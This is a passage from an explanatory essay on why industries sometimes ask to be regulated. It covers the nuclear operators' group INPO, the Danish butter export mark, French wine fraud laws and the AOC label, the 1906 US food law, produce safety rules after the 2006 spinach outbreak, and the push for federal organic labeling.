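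Safe operation also saves the operator money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A nuclear utility that neglects maintenance therefore bears some of the cost itself, whereas the cheat among the ten firms passes nearly all of it on.

Insurers supplied a penalty that a trade association could not. The utilities' mutual insurer considered INPO's grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. It also required the utilities it covered to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

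The strongest threat came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which had the legal power to close a plant where INPO's engineers had found problems. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

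Other industries' experience also suggests that the threat of government action matters. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, reports research on advertising and commodity exchanges in which the industry's own regulators became strict only when they thought the state might step in. Electric utilities in the United States offered a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator held back from making rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The voluntary plan did not prevent the spill, but this was a single accident, and a rule might not have prevented it either.

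INPO's weakness is that it has no power over companies that don't join. According to Camacho, every American utility with a nuclear plant was a member in April 2026, but only one of nine start-ups in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers had not yet seen the gains in reliability and tended to regard INPO as more red tape. The NRC planned to inspect existing plants less often, and its chairman defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is partly circular if fear of the NRC helps make INPO effective.

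### Standards imposed by large buyers

Customers may also bind producers to a standard. A supermarket chain can refuse lettuce from any farm that fails its inspection, and a farmer who needs the order has to comply, even if he never signed a code. Unlike a shopper, the chain can check the farm, and it punishes cheating by buying elsewhere. In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, the lawyer Stephen Maurer credits private schemes with a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide and says that private food standards in Europe have changed farming as far away as Australia.

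Maurer argues that such standards work only where buyers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins. A supplier in that position cannot afford to lose a large order. Not all the buyers have to agree, because once enough of them insist on a standard, a supplier that serves only the rest loses money.

Many trades do not meet these conditions. A grower who sells at a roadside stall has no large buyer to satisfy, and a maker with wide margins can turn one down. Maurer also observes that successful private standards avoid raising consumer prices. In the ten-firm example, a standard of 4 makes the goods five times as expensive, and large buyers are unlikely to impose such a standard unless their customers will notice what they are paying for. Buyers may also disagree with each other, leaving suppliers with rival standards, as happened with timber.

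Private checking also fails when firms can choose their own inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators used credit-rating agencies' grades for bundles of loans to set how much capital banks had to hold against them. Banks could shop around for a good rating (Volden and Wiseman 2012, *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*), and they had too little capital when the loans went bad.

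A law can send inspectors into a plant without its owner's consent, and it can fine firms that never joined anything. California's leafy-greens agreement falls between a promise and a law, since joining is voluntary but government inspectors enforce it. Passing a law does not guarantee inspections or fines, however. Volden and Wiseman model a government that sets a quality standard it cannot enforce. In their model, if nobody can observe what a firm makes, the firm makes low-quality goods whatever the standard, unless lawsuits or activists threaten to expose it. Honest producers therefore need the government to pay for inspectors, or to make the industry pay for them. A producer who asks for a strict standard but opposes inspection is asking for little more than a promise.

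## Export quality marks: Danish butter and its parallels

Denmark's butter dairies created a voluntary shared quality mark in 1901. In 1903 they asked the government to make it compulsory, and a 1906 law did so. Exporters of Danish butter had to use the mark until 1991.

### Butter that was not Danish

In the late nineteenth century cheap grain from America and Ukraine undercut Danish farmers, who turned from growing grain to producing butter, bacon and eggs. Most of the butter went to Britain. It had once travelled mainly through Hamburg, but a direct trade grew up after Denmark lost Schleswig and Holstein to Prussia in the war of 1864 (Lampe and Sharp 2014, *How the Danes Discovered Britain*). By 1900 butter exports were worth about 9 percent of Denmark's national income, according to Henriksen and O'Rourke (2003, *Incentives, Technology and the Shift to Year-Round Dairying*). Much of the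 butter came from cooperative dairies, owned jointly by the farmers who supplied the milk.

A British shopper could taste whether butter was good but could not tell where it came from, so dealers could sell other butter as Danish. Some of the confusion began in Denmark itself, because butter shipped from Copenhagen was not always Danish. According to Krenchel (1919), in *Danmarks Handel og Industri*, a handbook for the Danish trade ministry, merchants imported rather large quantities of Finnish and Swedish butter and re-exported it to England and Germany. Danish firms also handled much of the butter that Siberia exported.

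Svendsen describes the dairies' response in *Fra selvorganisering til statsregulering*. In 1899 the dairy associations of Jutland resolved to stop people at home and in England from mistaking foreign butter for Danish. The provincial associations founded a Butter Mark Association at Odense in September 1900, with the farmer Anders Nielsen as chairman, and the first marked casks left the country in July 1901. The mark showed a lur, a Bronze Age horn. A Copenhagen butter-trade paper reported that the mark had met with complete indifference in London and Copenhagen, but the dairies joined quickly. By July 1906 the association had 1,315 members, nearly every dairy in Denmark.

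### Why a club with almost no outsiders wanted a law

Nielsen's difficulty was with enforcement. In his report for 1903 he complained that the courts had given the association no means of holding members to its rules, and that anyone could print the paper or make the cask staves that carried the mark. The association could fine a member who ordered marked materials from an unauthorised supplier, but it could not fine a merchant. Free riding by non-members cannot have been the main problem, because Nielsen later said that only 13 dairies were outside the association when the law came in.

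The number of dairies further weakened each one's incentive to improve its butter. If 1,315 equal dairies had shared one reputation, each would have received less than a thousandth of the reward for improving its own butter. The actual incentive was stronger because the merchants who bought a dairy's butter every week could judge its quality, although shoppers could not.

In December 1903 the association and the country's main farming organisations asked the agriculture minister to make the mark compulsory on all Danish butter, whether exported or sold at home. Nielsen warned that the mark's benefits would disappear the day control slackened or the dairies stopped acting together. The request went against the beliefs of many cooperative farmers, especially in western and northern Jutland, who regarded state control as an evil. But an 1898 law had already set a precedent by requiring dairies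 to pasteurise the cream they churned, heating it enough to kill germs. A compulsory mark would assure buyers that the butter was both Danish and pasteurised, neither of which they could tell by taste.

### What the laws required

The *Law concerning Trade in and Importation and Exportation of Agricultural Products* (1906), passed by the Rigsdag, the Danish parliament, required the mark on the packing of all exported Danish butter, except butter in sealed tins labelled as Danish. Only butter made from pasteurised cream could carry the mark, so a dairy that used raw cream could not export in casks. Other clauses dealt with Nielsen's complaints. Nobody could copy the mark, or make the stamps and printing blocks for it, without the minister's permission. Foreign butter could not travel through Denmark in marked packing, and exporters could not put a Danish place name on foreign butter. Butter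 makers, importers and exporters all had to register with the police and keep a record of their trade.

A second law, in April 1911, added a test of the butter itself. A dairy that wanted the mark had to write to the police, who checked that it had the equipment to pasteurise and then informed a state inspector. The dairy could then buy packing and paper slips printed with the mark. The slips lay directly on the butter, which made it harder to refill a used cask with something else. The minister could require letters or numbers on the marked materials, presumably so that inspectors could trace a bad cask to its maker. A dairy that closed had to return its unused packing and slips.

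The 1911 law also set the standard for exported butter. The dairy had to heat its cream or milk to at least 80°C, and the butter could contain no more than 16 percent water and no preservative except salt. Inspectors could enter dairies, shops, railway stations, quays and ships' holds and take samples, for which they paid the current price. Illegal exports carried a fine of 100 to 2,500 kroner, and packing foreign butter under the Danish mark carried a fine of 500 to 5,000. The police published the names of some repeat offenders in the newspapers.

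The worst penalty was the loss of the mark. Officials in Copenhagen held surprise butter exhibitions every week, and dairies had to send a sample on request. According to Krenchel, a dairy whose butter was poor lost the use of the mark and with it the right to export. The law allowed the minister to suspend such a dairy temporarily. Henriksen and O'Rourke put exports to Britain at 92 percent of Danish production in 1908, so even a short suspension shut a dairy out of nearly its whole market, a penalty far heavier than producers usually risk by cheating on a voluntary code.

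Rules for butter sold in Denmark were looser. It could contain up to 20 percent water, although anything over 16 percent had to carry the label "Vandsmør", or water butter. The lur was therefore a minimum quality standard for exports, because no cask of butter could leave the country without it, and an optional quality mark at home.

### How the dairies lost control of their mark

Nielsen had expected the dairies to run the scheme themselves. In his report for 1904 he assured members that parliament understood their wish to administer the law through the association. According to Svendsen, the ministry followed the association's advice at first but became less and less willing to do so. In 1908 the association had to ask officials to consult the dairies before revising the law. Yet in the autumn of 1909 the dairies themselves asked the ministry for a legal limit on water in export butter.

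The bill that came back early in 1910 also contained rules on cleanliness and a state inspection of dairies, which the dairies had not asked for. They then fought over wording, because they wanted the minister to act on their recommendation. The draft had him act after consulting them, which he believed left him free to ignore their advice. The final text on inspection came close to a compromise the dairies had proposed. It let the minister waive police supervision wherever the trade set up a control system he approved, and he could make rules for suspending dairies only at the request of their own organisation.

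The change that hurt the association most came at the bill's third reading, when a clause appeared that would strike its mark from the Danish trademark register. The association feared this would leave the mark unprotected in Europe outside England. The members still decided not to oppose the bill, and the state registered the mark as its own. The association dissolved itself in 1912. One member said that the dairies should never have brought the matter to parliament, and Nielsen had already complained in 1910 that they had got nothing in return. But he was speaking during a wave of personal criticism, and the dairies did get the ban on copying and the legal penalties he had wanted.

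Leland worried that a trade setting its own standard would set it too high. Denmark's dairies asked for the rule and shaped much of it, but the ministry had the final say, and the producers themselves then complained that the rules were too heavy.

### How much the mark was worth

Henriksen and O'Rourke find that Denmark's share of British butter imports rose to more than 40 percent by 1914. Danish butter also sold at a higher price than its rivals. Higgins and Mordhorst (2008), in *Reputation and export performance*, argue that better technology and organisation were not enough to guarantee this premium, because other countries had learned to make butter of comparable quality. They see the quality mark as vital to maintaining Denmark's reputation, along with state inspection and the prosecution of sellers who passed off other butter as Danish.

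Henriksen and O'Rourke point to a different advantage. Danish farmers learned to produce butter in winter, while cows elsewhere gave most of their milk in summer. In 1909 Irish creameries made only 22 percent of their butter from November to April. Winter butter could fetch over 30 percent more than summer butter, and a grocer who could rely on Danish supplies all year had little reason to switch. Irish creameries complained that they had to offer a discount every spring to win back their customers.

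The shift is visible in British trade figures. In 1881 the gap between Denmark's highest and lowest monthly shipments was about 90 percent of the monthly average. By 1914 it had fallen to 30 or 40 percent, while Germany's had grown from about 100 percent to 400 or 500. Winter prices were no better in Denmark than elsewhere, so farmers in other countries had the same incentive but did not respond in the same way. The Danish change was gradual and began twenty years before the first marked cask.

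The mark therefore cannot explain how Danish butter became popular, since dealers in the 1890s would not have passed off other butter as Danish unless the name was already valuable. The mark may well explain why the name kept its value, as Higgins and Mordhorst argue, but that is hard to test because nearly every dairy adopted it within a few years, leaving no group of unmarked Danish dairies to compare with the rest.

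Ireland is a poor substitute for such a group because it differed from Denmark in too many ways. *Competition between organisational forms in Danish and Irish dairying* notes that Denmark gained its market share largely at Ireland's expense, and that historians usually credit Danish cooperatives. It adds that large private creameries in Ireland were better placed to resist cooperatives than those in Denmark. In the earlier model of two exporting countries, the one with a legal standard takes customers from the one without, but Ireland would probably have lost customers to winter butter anyway.

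A price premium can also have causes other than quality. In October 1934 a news report headed *Butter Trade* put the London price of Danish butter 50 shillings a hundredweight, or about 5 pence a pound, above that of butter from New Zealand and Australia. It attributed the difference largely to heavy German buying, which had left less Danish butter for London.

Denmark extended the lur mark to bacon in 1908, and according to *Danmarks Handel og Industri* only bacon with the mark could be exported to the United Kingdom. Higgins and Mordhorst (2015) argue in *Bringing Home the “Danish” Bacon* that Denmark's lead in the British bacon market also depended on cooperation between the state and producers. Britain's agriculture ministry tried to promote a "British" bacon brand, but producers could not agree on which bacon should carry it, and British pigs and bacon varied too much in quality for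 the brand to mean anything.

### The end of the compulsory mark

The state gave up the mark 85 years after making it compulsory. Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om tilvirkning og forhandling* (1991), a government bill with explanatory notes, was to end the duty to use the lur mark on exports and hand the mark to the dairies' joint organisation on 1 March 1991. The stated reason was that quality control should no longer be a public matter. The state expected to save about 2 million kroner a year and lose about 100,000 in butter fines. Dairies had bought the marked packing while the state paid for control and administration, but now the dairies' organisation would pay for everything.

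The agreement kept some of the protection a law had given. Any approved dairy in Denmark could use the mark if it met the conditions, whether or not it belonged to the organisation, and the ministry could take the mark back until 1996. Trademark law caused trouble, as it had in 1911. The state had registered the mark in 51 countries, and in some, such as Germany, it would have temporarily lost protection during the transfer, so the ministry planned to remain the owner there. The mark survives on Lurpak, a butter brand that the dairy company Arla Foods now owns.

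### American meat and Japanese exports

The United States began inspecting meat for export because European governments had banned American meat. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, Congress ordered the inspections in the summer of 1890, after an epidemic of hog cholera in 1889, but the Europeans kept their bans because nobody was inspecting the live animals. Congress required that too in March 1891.

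Historians disagree about who wanted the meat inspection law. Mises Wire credits pressure from the big meat packers, who had the most to gain from reopening European markets. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap 1992) emphasises the packers' opponents. Cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago was displacing local slaughterhouses, and farmers feared the market power of the few large firms that bought their cattle. Libecap ties the law closely to the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopolies, which drew on the same fears.

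Patrick Newman, an economist at the University of Tampa and a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, combines the two accounts. He argues that rivals demanded harsh inspection to hurt the Chicago packers, who then lobbied to turn the proposals to their own advantage. The public paid for the inspectors, and Newman regards this as a subsidy to the leading packers that raised prices and drove out weaker firms. Danish dairies asked for a rule on themselves, whereas many of the Americans who wanted inspection hoped it would apply to others. Federal inspection never ended, and Congress greatly expanded it in 1906.

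Japan's rules came from a bad reputation that covered almost everything it made. The stated aim of the *Law concerning Control of Export Commodities* (1948) was to "enhance good reputation" and improve the quality of exports. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade Tension Part 2*, "Made in Japan" had meant junk and shoddy copies, and the government refused to let companies export products that failed its tests. The initiative seems to have come more from officials who needed foreign currency than from manufacturers, although manufacturers stood to gain from a better reputation. Exporters probably bore most of the cost, since they could not ship products that failed.

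In 1957 Japan replaced its 1948 act with an Export Inspection Law, which covered goods such as cameras, binoculars and sewing machines. Japan's sewing machines overtook the American company Singer's in number that year and in quality by 1969. Inspection was only one of several causes, as the makers had also standardised their parts and worked steadily on their designs. The law lasted until 1997, long after most buyers had stopped seeing Japanese goods as shoddy copies.

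## Food purity and safety laws that producers asked for

Danish dairies wanted a law mainly to stop others from selling butter under their name. French winegrowers had a harder problem, because many of the people selling fake wine were winegrowers themselves.

### French wine after the vine blight

Phylloxera, an aphid from North America that kills vines by feeding on their roots, appeared in France in 1863. Average wine output fell from 57.4 million hectolitres a year in 1863–75 to 31.7 million in 1879–92, according to *Phylloxera, Price Volatility and Institutional Innovation in France’s Domestic Wine Markets, 1870-1911* (Simpson, 2004). Merchants made up some of the shortage with imports and raisin wine. Growers made sugar wine by adding sugar and water to grapes they had already pressed, then fermenting and colouring the mixture. By 1890 raisin and sugar wines officially supplied a sixth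 of French consumption.

Growers replanted with vines grafted onto resistant American roots, and by 1900 harvests had nearly recovered, but imitation wine stayed on the market. In 1903 a poor harvest raised the price of wine just as the state cut the sugar tax. That year 35 communities in the Hérault, part of the southern wine region known as the Midi, officially produced 1 million hectolitres of wine and sold nearly 2.3 million. In 1905 the Paris municipal laboratory tested 617 samples and judged 500 doctored or adulterated.

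Wine fraud carried little risk. *Aux origines de la C.G.V. dans le Midi* (Gavignaud-Fontaine, 2008) describes a man who made and sold 12,000 hectolitres of artificial wine, for which a court in Nîmes fined him 16 francs, about the price of one hectolitre. Honest growers had to match such sellers' prices because many merchants judged cheap wine only by its alcohol content. Between 1900 and 1906, growers in the Midi sold five of seven harvests at or below cost.

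Fraud was probably not the only cause of the low prices. The governing Radical party blamed overproduction, and Simpson's figures show that the total wine supply in the 1900s was about the same as before the blight. Sugar wine also became less profitable once harvests recovered and the state raised the sugar tax again. Growers still had a reason to attack sugar wine, because it competed with their grapes much as margarine competed with butter. A ban would have raised the price of real wine even if every drinker had known which wine they were buying.

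In 1893, wine growers' societies and deputies in the Midi began demanding an end to artificial and watered wine and the prosecution of every kind of fraud. Some 15,000 people demonstrated at Béziers in July 1905. On 1 August the French parliament passed a general law against fraud in food and farm goods, which defined wine as exclusively the product of the vine and made it illegal to mislabel its origin. Gavignaud-Fontaine writes that the law had no effect at first because the state did not pay for enforcement.

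The protests of 1907 were far larger. A meeting of 300 people in a village on 24 March led to weekly demonstrations, and on 9 June more than half a million people marched in Montpellier. The government jailed the leaders, and seven people died in the unrest. But on 29 June parliament gave the growers much of what they wanted. According to *Les vignerons du Midi et la réglementation française du marché des vins* (Gavignaud-Fontaine, 2005), the new law raised the tax on sugar for winemaking and made merchants declare any sugar sale of more than 25 kilograms. Growers had to declare the size of every harvest, which would expose anyone who sold more wine than he had declared. In September a decree listed for the first time the treatments winemakers could use.

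That month the growers also founded the Confédération générale des vignerons du Midi to look for fraud and take offenders to court. The law of 1905 gave it the legal means to do so, which the Danish butter association lacked. In 1911–12 the confederation's 30 agents carried out 3,042 investigations, which led to 601 successful prosecutions.

The leading champagne houses had meanwhile tried a voluntary code, under which members of their association promised to sell as champagne only wine they had made in the region from local grapes. When one house, Mercier, refused to stop sending wine to Germany and Luxembourg for its second fermentation, the association expelled it but did not tell the public. Many makers of cheap champagne had never joined. Gehrig and Jost's model of a self-policing club assumes that customers hear of every expulsion, but champagne drinkers did not hear of this one.

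### Names without standards

The 1905 law also allowed officials to decide which places could use a famous wine name, or appellation. They drew boundaries for Champagne in 1908 and for Bordeaux in 1911. Simpson finds that growers of ordinary Bordeaux wanted the name for themselves because growers in the Midi made table wine more cheaply. Bordeaux's merchants objected because they blended local wine with wine from elsewhere. In 1889, the British consual had estimated that about half the cask wine shipped from Bordeaux to Britain contained wine from outside the region. Owners of the great châteaux had their own famous names and took little interest. In Champagne, growers in the Aube were furious at being left out, and in 1911 troops had to stop crowds from destroying wine brought in from other regions.

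The boundaries kept outsiders from using a name but did little about the quality of wine made inside them, so growers with land there could legally free ride on the name's reputation. *How Big is the “Lemons” Problem?* (Mérel, Ortiz-Bobea and Paroissien, 2021) describes a grower within the limits of Barsac, a name known for white wine. He grafted white grapes on to a red-wine vineyard whose clay soil was unsuitable for them. When someone told him the wine would never deserve the name, he replied that he was breaking no rule and that all the other growers were planning to do the same.

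A law of 1919 moved decisions about appellations from officials to the courts, but most judges, like the officials, defined only an area. From 1931 the state restricted the production of ordinary wine, and growers claimed new appellations to escape the limits. Haeck, Meloni and Swinnen (2019), in *The Value of Terroir*, found that the early appellations greatly raised the prices of some Champagne wines but had no significant effect on the prices of Bordeaux or other Champagne wines.

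In 1935 parliament created a stricter label, the *appellation d'origine contrôlée* (AOC). To get one, a local growers' organisation had to petition a national committee of growers, wholesalers, members of parliament and officials. The rules for each AOC named the eligible plots of land and the permitted grapes, and usually set a maximum yield and a minimum alcohol content. Government inspectors checked the vineyards, and in 1942 they reported 120 pruning offences in Champagne alone. The AOC was optional, like the USDA Organic seal. At first, growers could still sell wine under the old appellation of the same name without meeting the new rules. Some local organisations had this option removed for their wines from 1938, and the state removed it for the rest in 1942–43.

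Mérel and colleagues estimated what the AOC was worth using the average price of wine in each French department, an area about the size of an American county, from 1907 to 1969. Departments gained AOC land at different times and in different amounts, so the researchers could test whether prices rose more where more land became eligible. They accounted for lasting differences between departments, events that affected a whole wine region in a given year, and the size of the harvest.

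Prices rose by 42 percent in a department whose vineyards all became eligible, relative to one where none did. About 32 percent of French vineyards were eligible by the end of the period. Multiplying these figures gives a rise of about 13 percent in the value of the whole wine market.

Better wine also costs more to make. Mérel and colleagues could not observe the extra cost, so they inferred it from how many eligible growers claimed the label as the premium for AOC wine changed. They concluded that the cost took up at most 47 percent of the added value, leaving a net gain of at least 7 percent.

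Several checks support the result. Prices in future AOC departments had not been rising faster than elsewhere in the 30 years before the reform, and production did not fall, so growers were not just selling less wine at a higher price. A comparison between departments could still overstate the gain if AOC wine lowered the price of ordinary wine by drawing customers away from it, as happened to the unregulated country in the earlier example of two exporters. The welfare model assumes this did not happen. The estimate also covers only the 1935 law. The laws of 1905 and 1907 may have reduced outright fraud, but Mérel and colleagues think the early boundaries probably increased buyers' uncertainty about quality.

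### The American food law of 1906

American producers campaigned for food laws in the same period, often targeting a competitor's product. New foods such as margarine, refrigerated beef and baking powder made with alum were cheaper than the goods they replaced, and buyers could not easily tell what was in them. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes studies from the 1880s and 1890s that found watered milk, butter mixed with margarine, and lard mixed with cottonseed oil. There was much less evidence that such food was poisonous.

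Many groups wanted a federal law, but they wanted different things from it. Makers of straight whiskey wanted rivals to disclose what was in blended whiskey. Corn and hog farmers wanted a law against lard containing cottonseed oil. Doctors wanted limits on patent medicines, which were sometimes dangerous and took away their patients. Large food companies wanted one federal rule in place of many state rules, and the director of a Chicago wholesaler complained that he needed a lawyer for each state. Women's organisations wanted honest labels. Harvey Wiley, head of the federal Bureau of Chemistry, wanted a law that his bureau would enforce.

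These quarrels blocked every bill for more than a decade. The Senate passed one in 1892, but cottonseed interests stopped it in the House. By 1900, one of the two groups of baking-powder makers would oppose any wording. According to Law and Libecap, journalists ended the deadlock. In late 1905 Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, using material from Wiley's bureau, and in 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filth in Chicago's meat plants. That year Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade.

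Law and Libecap tested this account on two Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to consider a similar bill and one in February 1906 on the Act. They estimated how the chance of a yes vote varied with the industries and reform groups in a senator's state, allowing for party and ideology. In 1903, senators from states that made straight whiskey were more likely to vote yes, while senators from states that made blended whiskey or a lot of patent medicine were less likely to. Reform groups had no clear effect.

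By 1906 the blenders and the medicine makers no longer had a significant effect. Straight-whiskey states still supported the Act, and states with more doctors now leaned towards it, though the evidence on doctors is weaker. The clearest change was that senators were now much more likely to vote yes where the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group that opposed alcohol, collected more dues per person. The presence of large food manufacturers made no significant difference in either year, even though such firms had asked Congress for a uniform law.

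The test is limited because it compares a procedural vote with a final one and counts only three states as blended-whiskey states and four as straight-whiskey states. In 1906 only four senators voted against the Act, yet just 71 percent of senators count as having voted for it. Most of the others must have been absent, so the 1906 results partly reflect attendance. The test also cannot separate the effect of the journalism from anything else that changed between the two votes. Its results fit the history that Law and Libecap tell from other records, in which producers set much of the agenda and public anger got the law passed.

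The producers who hoped to hurt their rivals gained less than they expected. Wiley tried to enforce the Act in favour of straight whiskey and of food makers who used no preservatives, but he resigned after much controversy, and the career officials who followed him had no allegiance to those producers. The bureau was small and struggled to win in court, so it relied on advising firms and certifying their products. This improved many foods but shut out few competitors. Patent medicines, which had caused most of the outrage, escaped effective control, partly because a 1912 amendment required the bureau to prove fraud.

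### Fresh produce after the 2006 spinach outbreak

In September 2006, a century after the Act, bagged spinach carrying a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli* made about 200 people ill and killed at least three. Investigators eventually traced the spinach to a single field in San Benito County, California. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau, had first warned Americans not to eat bagged spinach and then extended the warning to all fresh spinach. The FDA took about a week to narrow the warning to three California counties, and in the meantime growers in other states could not sell clean spinach either.

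The loss lasted much longer than the warning. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated that over the next 68 weeks shoppers spent about 20 percent less on bagged spinach than they otherwise would have. Spending on all leafy greens fell by only about 1 percent, because many people bought other greens instead. This gave lettuce growers some protection from a spinach scare, but spinach growers could still lose sales because of contamination on another spinach farm. Tomato growers had a similar experience in 2008, when officials suspected tomatoes of spreading salmonella. McQuade and colleagues note that packers washed and processed tomatoes from many farms together, so no grower could set his own apart. Investigators later attributed the outbreak mainly to hot peppers.

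California's growers and shippers responded in early 2007 with the leafy-greens agreement. Companies that ship and process the greens join voluntarily, but members may buy only from farms that follow set practices for things like irrigation water and animals in the fields. State inspectors audit the farms. Companies handling nearly all of California's leafy greens joined, and Arizona soon set up a similar scheme. Neither scheme could bind growers in other states or abroad, whose contaminated spinach would do just as much harm.

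In January 2007 the United Fresh Produce Association, a national trade group, called for mandatory federal standards that would be the same for a given crop wherever it was grown, including abroad. Large growers who already paid for inspections stood to gain if other growers had to pay for them too. But the demand is also consistent with growers sharing a reputation, since shoppers who are afraid of spinach avoid it without checking which state it came from.

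Congress took up the idea in what became the Food Safety Modernization Act. In November 2010 the Senate's managers added an exemption for small farms that Senator Jon Tester of Montana, an organic farmer, had promoted. It covered farms with average food sales under $500,000 a year if they sold more than half their food directly to consumers, or to shops and restaurants in the same state or within 275 miles. United Fresh, the Produce Marketing Association, Western Growers and other produce groups wrote to the senators in charge that they could no longer support the bill. They objected that the exemption depended on a farm's size and customers rather than on the risk of contamination. The Senate passed the bill anyway on 30 November, by 73 votes to 25, and President Obama signed it in January 2011.

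Whether the exemption was large enough to matter depends on how buyers judge a crop. In the earlier example of ten firms, buyers judge by average quality, and under a legal minimum of 4 each firm earns about 2.5 on a good that sells for 10.5. Suppose exempt farms supply 1 percent of total output at quality 0 and total output stays the same. The price falls by 0.16, and the regulated firms lose about 6 percent of their profit. If exempt farms supplied 16 percent, the regulated firms would earn nothing. By this estimate, a small exemption weakens the rule but does not make it useless.

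However, contamination from one field had stopped the sale of spinach from the whole country, and a farm with a tiny share of output could do the same. Regulated growers would then lose sales after paying for precautions that had no effect on the source of the contamination. The exemption therefore removed part of the benefit that larger growers expected from accepting the rules.

Supporters of small farms argued that the law's fixed costs would ruin those farms, and that each one's food reaches few people. They also argued that food from exempt farms can be traced, because the Act requires these farms to show their name and address on the label or where they sell the food. Someone who falls ill after buying salad at a farm stand knows which farm it came from. That argument is strong for direct sales, but an exempt farm may sell nearly half of its food through other channels, where a shipper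 may mix it with other farms' crops. When an outbreak begins, officials may also have to warn people about a whole crop before they know which farm is responsible.

The small growers' fear about costs suggests another motive for the trade groups, since a rule without exemptions would have cost small competitors more per acre. But United Fresh had asked for the same standard everywhere nearly four years before the Senate added the exemption, so its demand did not originate as a response to Tester.

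The FDA issued its produce safety rule in 2015. The rule covers fruit and vegetables that people usually eat raw, and it leaves out farms that sell no more than $25,000 of produce a year and those Congress had exempted. The largest farms had to comply with most of it from January 2018, and routine inspections began in 2019. The FDA postponed the requirements for irrigation water, which growers had found too complicated. In the spring of 2018, romaine lettuce from the area around Yuma, Arizona, made 210 people ill and killed five, and investigators found the same strain of *E. coli* in an irrigation canal. Arizona's leafy-greens agreement was about ten years old by then.

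A revised water rule in 2024 replaced routine testing for bacteria with a yearly assessment of the risks to each farm's water. Large farms had until April 2025 to comply, small farms until April 2026 and very small ones until April 2027. A separate rule under the same Act requires companies to keep detailed records of where leafy greens and other risky foods come from. These records should help officials find the farm responsible for contamination sooner, which would spare other farms some of the damage. The rule was due to take effect in January 2026, but in 2025 the FDA moved to delay it until July 2028.

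## The organic label

A false organic claim is harder to detect than *E. coli* in spinach, which laboratories can find and which makes people ill. No routine test shows whether a farmer grew a carrot with compost or synthetic fertiliser. Pesticide tests help a little, but an honest grower's crop may carry spray that drifted from the next field, and a dishonest one may use chemicals that leave no trace by harvest. Verifying the claim therefore requires inspecting the farm and its records, which shoppers cannot do.

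Most businesses in the trade are no better able than shoppers to tell whether goods are organic. *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a US Department of Agriculture rule, traces organic corn from a farm through a grain elevator, a commodity trader, a storage company, a grain supplier and a feed mill to an egg farmer, who feeds it to chickens. If someone along the way swapped it for ordinary corn, the egg farmer would unknowingly sell ordinary eggs as organic.

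Lynch describes a 1989 California survey in which more than half of shoppers relied on labels or shop displays to identify organic food. Over 40 percent relied on the seller's reputation, and about 20 percent looked for a certifier's seal. Dishonest sellers could therefore mislead many shoppers just by labeling ordinary food as organic.

### The carrots of 1988

Some Californian growers had been trying to protect the word "organic" since 1973, when they founded California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF) to write standards and check that members kept to them. By 1989 the United States had more than 40 certifying groups, according to Mother Earth News, with similar but not identical rules. CCOF certified a farm after one year of organic methods, while a bill under discussion in California would have required three. Processed food labelled organic might contain 40 to 100 percent organic ingredients.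 California had a law on organic labels but no procedure for enforcing it, according to New Hope Network's *From the organic history book*.

In the spring of 1988, Pacific Organics, a packing firm in Rainbow, north of San Diego, was selling organic carrots when nobody else had any. A health food shop owner complained that they did not look right. The Los Angeles Times' *Dubious Roots* reports that Claris Ritter, who worked for a much larger organic broker in Los Angeles, then visited the firm unannounced. According to Mother Earth News, the rival's investigator found and photographed workers putting ordinary carrots into organic bags. The Los Angeles Times' *Growers Reap Benefits of Move to Organic Farming* later reported that the carrots came from Mexico, where farmers had grown them with pesticides. CCOF pressed the state health department, which shut the firm down. It took a lawsuit to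 make the state act, according to the Real Organic Project's *Bob Scowcroft*, an interview with the man who ran CCOF at the time.

Some organic advocates took the case as proof that the industry could police itself. Mother Earth News thought this overstated, since CCOF could discipline its own members but not other firms. The fraud was also discovered partly because the carrots were out of season and a competitor knew enough to wonder where they had come from. At harvest time, the same carrots might have fooled everyone. Meanwhile, the reward for cheating was growing. In 1989 a television report about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, sent shoppers looking for organic food, and prices rose sharply.

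### How the growers got their law

A trade group was trying to get certifiers to agree on a minimum definition of organic, but progress was slow. Many growers were wary of asking Washington to set one instead. Senator Fowler of Georgia had twice introduced an organic bill that left the definition to the secretary of agriculture, so any later secretary could have loosened it. Growers also remembered that federal officials had once made a company label its peanut butter "imitation" because it contained nothing but peanuts.

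In 1989 Mark Lipson, CCOF's first paid employee, cold-called the Senate agriculture committee and reached a junior aide, Kathleen Merrigan, according to De Witte's *How researcher helped bring organic labeling policy to the nation* (2015). She took the idea of a federal organic law to the committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy of Vermont, and Lipson and other growers from around the country helped to draft the bill. The committee passed it unanimously on 27 April 1990. USDA, which would have regulated the industry under the bill, opposed it and proposed a commission to study the question, according to Sustainable Farming's *Senate agriculture committee moves organic legislation forward* (1990).

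Passing organic standards was harder in the House, whose farm bill did not include them until Peter DeFazio of Oregon proposed adding them from the floor. Mark Keating, who later helped USDA draft the standards, tells the story in Cooking Up Story's *How the Federal Government came to regulate the organic industry* (2009) and writes that no other floor amendment made it into the farm bill that year.

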